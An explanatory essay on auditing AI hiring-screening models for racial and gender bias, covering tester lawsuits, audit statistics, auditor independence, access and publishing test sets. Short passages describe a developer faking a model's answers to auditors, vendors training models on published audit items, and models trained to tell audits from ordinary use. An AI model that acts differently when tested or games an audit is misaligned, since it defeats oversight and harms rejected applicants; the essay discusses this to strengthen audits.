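The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and doesn't require paired tests. For hiring systems, the provider generally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The Act covers far more of how a company builds and monitors a system than Local Law 144 does, but it doesn't require the company to publish a table of selection rates.

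### Can a tester sue?

American courts have accepted evidence from human testers for decades. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she had no intention of renting, because the Fair Housing Act gives any person a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester couldn't sue on that basis because he had received truthful information.

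Employment law is less settled because Title VII has no identical right to information. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers who didn't want the job to sue under Title VII, but not under an older civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts. In a 1994 case against an employment agency, the appeals court in Washington held that the testers couldn't claim damages under the law at the time and hadn't shown that they were likely to suffer discrimination from the agency again.

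Later Supreme Court decisions have made testers' right to sue less secure. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Court held that a plaintiff can't sue over a violation of a statute without a concrete injury. In 2023 it dismissed a case about whether a tester could sue hotels over missing information about disability access, without deciding the question. In 2024 it limited a second part of *Havens*, which had let a fair housing organization sue because discrimination interfered with its work. An organization now can't establish an injury simply by spending money to investigate or oppose a practice.

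A fictitious applicant is a harder case than a human tester. Title VII protects individuals, and nobody loses an opportunity when an employer rejects an invented applicant such as Lakisha Washington. The employer hasn't turned away the researcher who invented her. An automated test of a model may not involve an employer's decision at all, since there is no vacancy and the model only returns an answer.

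Auditing hiring websites with false profiles can create legal risk, because many of the sites forbid them. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create profiles for fictitious job seekers and employers to test the sites for discrimination. A federal judge ruled that merely violating a site's terms of service wouldn't be a crime under the federal computer fraud law. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a website could still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

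Automated tests are therefore likely to be more useful as evidence in a rejected applicant's lawsuit than as the basis for a tester's own. The applicant doesn't need to establish a tester's right to sue, and her expert could submit thousands of paired applications to the same system. The employer would probably object if the expert had used a different version of the model, different instructions or a different cutoff. No appellate court seems to have decided how closely the tested system must match the one the employer used.

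## What evidence a bias audit should provide

Auditors, vendors and employers often reduce an audit to a short verdict. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

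A reader can take "passed" to mean that the test found no gap, that any gap is too small to matter, that the system treats applicants fairly in daily use, or that the employer has obeyed the law. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another.

### Showing that a gap exists

To show that a model responds to a group signal, an auditor needs a paired test with a gap too large to attribute to chance, and a list of every comparison she made. A few pairs with different outcomes or a collection of complaints aren't enough. A difference in selection rates between groups of real applicants isn't enough either, because it may come from their qualifications.

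The list matters because an auditor can make many comparisons. If she compares five groups with white applicants in four answer formats, she makes 20 comparisons, and without a correction for multiple comparisons she will probably find at least one statistically significant gap even if the model ignores names.

She could also use the same freedom to hide a real gap. If each of the four formats has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at least one will miss it 59% of the time, and she could publish only that result. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models that make the results look better.

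An auditor can prevent this by fixing a plan in advance that names the groups, applications, formats and main comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran did so, and separately reported the tests they added later. In a commercial audit, someone other than the auditor and the client should hold a dated copy of the plan, so that others can check that the auditor wrote it beforehand.

New York's audits show why this would help. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits, while others used newer data or a mixture. Each choice may be reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the auditor chose the data before or after seeing the results.

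An auditor also needs to know how often her method flags bias where there is none. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) describes an automated audit developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The audit labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". In an example with 100 candidates and five jobs, one of the borderline results was for the neutral baseline, which used resumes with no added group signal.

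### Measuring its size

A claim about the size of a disparity needs an estimate with a confidence interval, based on enough names and applications to represent those the system will receive. Neither a p-value nor a colored dashboard shows how large the disparity is. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard where every result was green, although the audit had used only test data.

The auditor must also say which decisions the estimate covers, because an average over many jobs can hide large gaps in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics' models score applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes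 the four-fifths rule.

The researchers then examined each position separately, as the federal guidelines require. In 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After a correction for multiple testing, the share fell to 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with such a disparity.

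Only two in five applicants had stated their race, so the true figures may differ. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate how much missing data could change a result and publish the selection rate of the people who didn't answer. In the earlier example, where 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If the auditor adds that the tool selected 25 of those 50, which she can do without learning their sex, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%.

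### Ruling out a gap

When a test finds no significant gap, the auditor should state an equivalence bound, the largest gap she would treat as negligible. She should also show that her analysis could have detected a gap that mattered, for example by planting a disparity in the data and checking that the analysis finds it. Otherwise the easiest way to get a favorable result would be to run a small test, since small tests often miss real gaps.

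The auditor should also choose the largest acceptable gap before seeing the data and explain the choice. Yashwant and colleagues report each result against two thresholds, a strict one for researchers and a looser one for executives and lawyers. They label the looser threshold clearly, but an employer could quote a "pass" without saying which threshold it met. The auditor also can't simply borrow a threshold from another audit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports that a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, and recommends resetting it for each deployment.

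Even a precise result near zero can mislead if the model can't judge applicants. A model that picks applicants at random has no callback gap, and neither does one that gives everyone the same score. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms for bias and competence. Several that appeared relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this the illusion of neutrality and proposes that every audit test for competence as well as bias.

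A bias audit should include some pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified and report how often the model prefers that applicant. This adds little work. Roy and colleagues had 15 experts review their job descriptions and pairs of resumes to check that the intended order of qualifications was right.

### Rewriting "no bias was found"

Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini is a good example of a result that a vendor might summarize as "no bias was found". This sentence doesn't say which system the auditor tested, what kind of bias she looked for, or how large a gap she could have missed. Gao and colleagues published enough detail to replace it with a much more useful statement:

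The auditor tested GPT-5.4-mini at temperature 0, with reasoning off and a fixed instruction to act as a hiring manager. She submitted 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications to 6,006 entry-level job postings, changing only the names. The callback rate was 0.14 percentage points lower for distinctively white names than for distinctively Black names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 points lower to 0.21 points higher. The data rule out an average gap of more than 0.43 points in either direction. The result doesn't cover other versions of the model, other instructions, or signals other than names.

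The limit of 0.43 points comes from the 90% interval, which we can calculate from the split pairs. The model accepted only the white name in 871 pairs and only the Black name in 904, so the standard error is about 0.175 points. The interval is

−0.137 ± 1.645 × 0.175, or about −0.43 to +0.15.

Gao and colleagues didn't choose a margin in advance, so a careful auditor would say that she calculated this limit afterwards. She should also report that the two decisions differed in 7.4% of the pairs, because readers might otherwise think the name never changed a decision.

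The longer statement is less reassuring than "no bias was found", but a reader can check it. An employer who uses a different prompt can see that the result may not apply to them, and a researcher who finds a gap of one point can see that their finding conflicts with the audit's.

### Calling a system fair

No single test can show that a deployed system is fair. Vohra and Ravikiran write that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests", and that their own results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompt, answer format and permissions, rather than of the language model alone.

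The auditor has to test the model version, instructions and cutoff that the employer uses, with the employer's own job advertisements, because an advertisement's wording can change which group a model favors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favor non-white candidates over white ones, while language about cultural fit put non-white candidates at a disadvantage. If an employer uses both kinds of advertisement, the two gaps could cancel out in an average over all its jobs.

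If the employer uses several answer formats, the auditor has to test each one. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their yes-or-no test with models that answered through a function call, which passes the decision directly to other software. They concluded that the format made no difference, but the estimated gap was 1.5 percentage points with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2, so this version of the test could have missed gaps several times larger than those the ordinary version could miss.

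Audits that don't measure the hiring decision are weaker still. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) considers a company choosing a model to summarize resumes. The company tests the candidate models for bias with ROUGE, a common score that measures how much of a reference text reappears in a summary. In a simulated hiring process, a model that did well on this test could still produce racial disparities in who was selected. The simulation was deliberately simple, but it shows why an auditor should also examine the decisions made using the summaries.

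An audit result also becomes out of date when the system changes. New York requires an annual audit, so a vendor that updates its model every three months could release three new versions between audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing version numbers made it hard to interpret changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits, because a different result could come from a new model or from new applicants. They recommend that every audit identify the version. An auditor who keeps her test applications can run them on the old and new versions and see which decisions changed.

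Even an audit that does all this covers only the signals and stages it tested. Listing those signals and stages would be more accurate than concluding that the model is "fair". The audit should also report the selection rates of real applicants, which can reveal a harmful rule that swapping names would not detect.

### What tests of public models say about vendors' products

Many vendors build their products on models that anyone can use, but a public test of such a model can't show whether a product built on it discriminates. The vendor adds instructions, may train the model further, and decides how a score leads to a rejection. Karvonen and Marks found gaps between groups close to zero under generic prompts, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points once they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to be selective.

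Some products don't use a language model to read resumes. A test of ChatGPT with thousands of names would provide no evidence about the pymetrics models, which don't use resumes.

Public tests can still refute general claims. A well-designed test can disprove a vendor's claim that its underlying model cannot respond to names. A gap in the public model's results is also a good reason to ask for a test of the product. The evidence is stronger if the vendor discloses the exact version, instructions and settings, because an outsider can then rebuild much of the system, though the test would still leave out the employer's cutoff and how recruiters use the score.

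### Accusing one company

To show that a company broke the law, an investigator needs evidence about that company's own decisions. For disparate treatment, she could run paired applications through the version of the system the company used when it rejected the applicant. For disparate impact, she needs the outcomes of real applicants for the job. The company can then respond that the practice is necessary. The disparities at individual pymetrics positions would justify such an inquiry, but they don't settle whether a company broke the law.

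The audits that New York employers publish often can't provide this evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found pooled data, as well as reports from different employers that seemed to contain identical results. In 62% of the audits, they couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for.

An industry-wide average is weak evidence against a single employer. A clean audit doesn't prove an employer innocent if it tested a later version of the model or different jobs. Investigators can reconstruct a disputed decision only if the company has kept the application, the model's instructions and a record of which version it used. Requiring companies to keep these may therefore help a rejected applicant more than publishing another ratio would.

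### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company she audits for her next contract has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 instead of yes or no. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. An outside firm that the company pays gets 2, as in most audits of algorithms today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays her and she has an enforceable right of access.

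They grade two other kinds of independence on the same scale. One is whether the company could have altered the evidence, such as the system's logs, without the auditor noticing. The other is whether an auditor who uses AI relies on the same model as the system she is testing, since the two may share blind spots. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor graded excellent on the other two still gets a poor overall grade if she relies on logs that the company could have edited.

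Adding AI reviewers doesn't fix the blind spots they share. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the reviewers are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, the same formula as for several test pairs from one job posting. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. For a similar reason, Yashwant and colleagues recommend that one model write the test resumes and a model from a different family score them.

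Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit sufficient when a model only scores applications and a human makes the decision. But the question of who pays the auditor applies in both cases.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends new ways of paying auditors and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The paper is written for developers of the most advanced models, but most of these recommendations would suit hiring audits too. A city could, for example, collect a fee from employers and assign the auditors itself. Gerchick and colleagues say their own ten recommendations leave the problems of licensing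 and shopping for auditors unresolved.

Standards bodies have done less on this point than the researchers propose. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, requires impartiality from the organizations that certify companies' AI management systems. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI and doesn't measure a callback gap. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that the British government's 2026 guidance on AI in the public sector calls for testing by people outside the project team without specifying how independent they must be.

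In the pymetrics study, a good contract gave the researchers the vendor's data and gave the vendor no right to edit, restrict or veto the research, although the researchers had to keep some company information confidential. But pymetrics agreed to these terms voluntarily, and a vendor that expects an embarrassing result may refuse.

### How much access is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to a system, though in practice this depends on what the company will allow. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested which kinds of access help. They trained 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups, then trained another network to estimate each gap from the models' answers and, in some versions, from their internal calculations as well.

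More queries helped the auditor much more than access to the network's internal calculations. With a reasonably large network, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a callback gap is a difference between average decisions, and the auditor can already see the decisions.

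The result was different in a second experiment, where the developer cheated by sometimes returning the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers could only guess which ones were false. With access to the internal calculations, the auditor ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% without it.

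These were tiny models with five numbers as input, so the figures don't apply to a screening model. It is still plausible that an auditor can measure a gap from the outside if she can send enough applications and trusts that the answers come from the real system. To check that they do, she could resubmit past applications and compare the answers with the decisions on record.

If an auditor needs to look inside a model, the vendor doesn't have to hand it over. Gerchick and colleagues mention an arrangement in which auditors run whatever tests they like through the company's servers without seeing the model's parameters. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate all the terms of access together, so that a vendor who refuses access to the internal calculations might allow many more queries instead.

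### Publishing the test without giving away the answers

Other researchers can check an audit only if they have its applications, names, instructions and results. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* comes with scripts that reproduce every number in it from public data. Vohra and Ravikiran released their code, prompts and raw responses.

A vendor can train its model on a published test, deliberately or not. The model might then treat the 40 names in the test equally and other names less equally. Developers could also use Vohra and Ravikiran's questions about a request's purpose to train models to tell audits from ordinary use. The researchers ask them not to, but have no way to enforce this.

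An auditor could release her method, code and a sample of the applications immediately, and give the rest to a regulator or another auditor who can repeat the analysis. She could publish the withheld applications once she has replaced them with new ones. Before the test, she could also publish a digital fingerprint of the complete file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, so that she could later prove she hadn't swapped any applications after seeing the results. Real applicants' resumes should always stay confidential.

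Audit results should be easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for New York's audits and noticed that some companies had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They propose a standard format that computers can read and a public archive, run by the enforcement agency, that would keep every version of each report.

### What small employers can afford

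Yashwant and colleagues argue that handmade tests are too expensive to repeat every time a company retrains its model. They propose having language models write the resumes instead. This saves work, but a model asked to change an applicant's gender may also make her sound less qualified. They try to avoid this by first creating neutral resumes and then adding signals of group membership in a separate step. An auditor should still have people check a sample of the resumes.

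A small employer with only a few hundred applicants a year would learn very little from an annual table of impact ratios, however much it spent on the audit, because the ratios would depend so much on chance. A paired test doesn't depend on the number of real applicants, and 1,000 pairs require only 2,000 requests to the model. Most of the cost is in designing the test and interpreting the results.

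The vendor could cover most of that cost by testing its standard settings once for all its clients. It could also supply ready-made pairs for each employer to run through its own instructions and job advertisements. This seems fairer than exempting small employers or asking each one to hire an auditor, but the vendor would have to let clients run the test and publish the results.

A good argument against verdicts such as "passed" is that an employer with a certificate may stop looking for problems. Some critics fear that cheap audits will do more harm than good for this reason, but the argument is weaker against small tests. A test of 200 pairs may still catch a large gap, and its confidence interval, if reported honestly, is too wide to reassure anyone very much.

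### When a small gap matters

With a gap of 0.43 percentage points, the limit in the rewritten statement, about one applicant in 230 would lose a callback. This effect on any one person is tiny compared with the ordinary unreliability of screening models. But if a vendor screened a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, they would receive 4,300 fewer callbacks.

Random errors matter less in total than errors that always go in the same direction, and a shared model can repeat the same error at every employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. They estimate that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This finding concerns individuals, not racial groups,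 but it shows that applying to several companies gives applicants little protection if those companies use the same vendor.

The right response to a small gap depends on who is responding. A regulator would rarely have good reason to investigate one small employer over a gap of half a percentage point, but the vendor has a much better reason to act because it can correct the model for every client at once. It would help if auditors also reported the expected number of lost callbacks per year, because the gap alone doesn't reflect the size of the system.

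Almost any gap between groups is statistically significant in a dataset this large, so vendors and regulators have to decide how many lost callbacks they will tolerate. They should preferably do so before they know which group would lose callbacks.

### Gaps that favor disadvantaged groups

Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test favored Black and female applicants. The researchers argue that a systematic preference in either direction violates equal treatment. Title VII also protects individuals of every race and sex, so a white man who loses an interview because of his name has been treated differently in the same legal sense as a Black woman who does.

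An employer who wants to correct past discrimination would need a deliberate and lawful policy, not an advantage that a model acquired by accident in training. The two gaps could still have different consequences. Large American employers contacted applicants with white names more often in Kline and colleagues' experiment, so a small screening advantage for applicants with Black names might partly make up for discrimination elsewhere. But nobody has designed these advantages as a remedy. They vary between models for no apparent reason, help applicants who never faced discrimination from the employer in question, and can reverse when the wording of an advertisement changes.

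A bias audit should apply the same statistical standard whether a model favors a group or penalizes it. An auditor who looks only for penalties against Black applicants would report nothing unusual about Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test. The audit should report which group the model favored, by how much, and with what uncertainty. People who disagree about whether the two directions are equally harmful can then at least argue from the same numbers.
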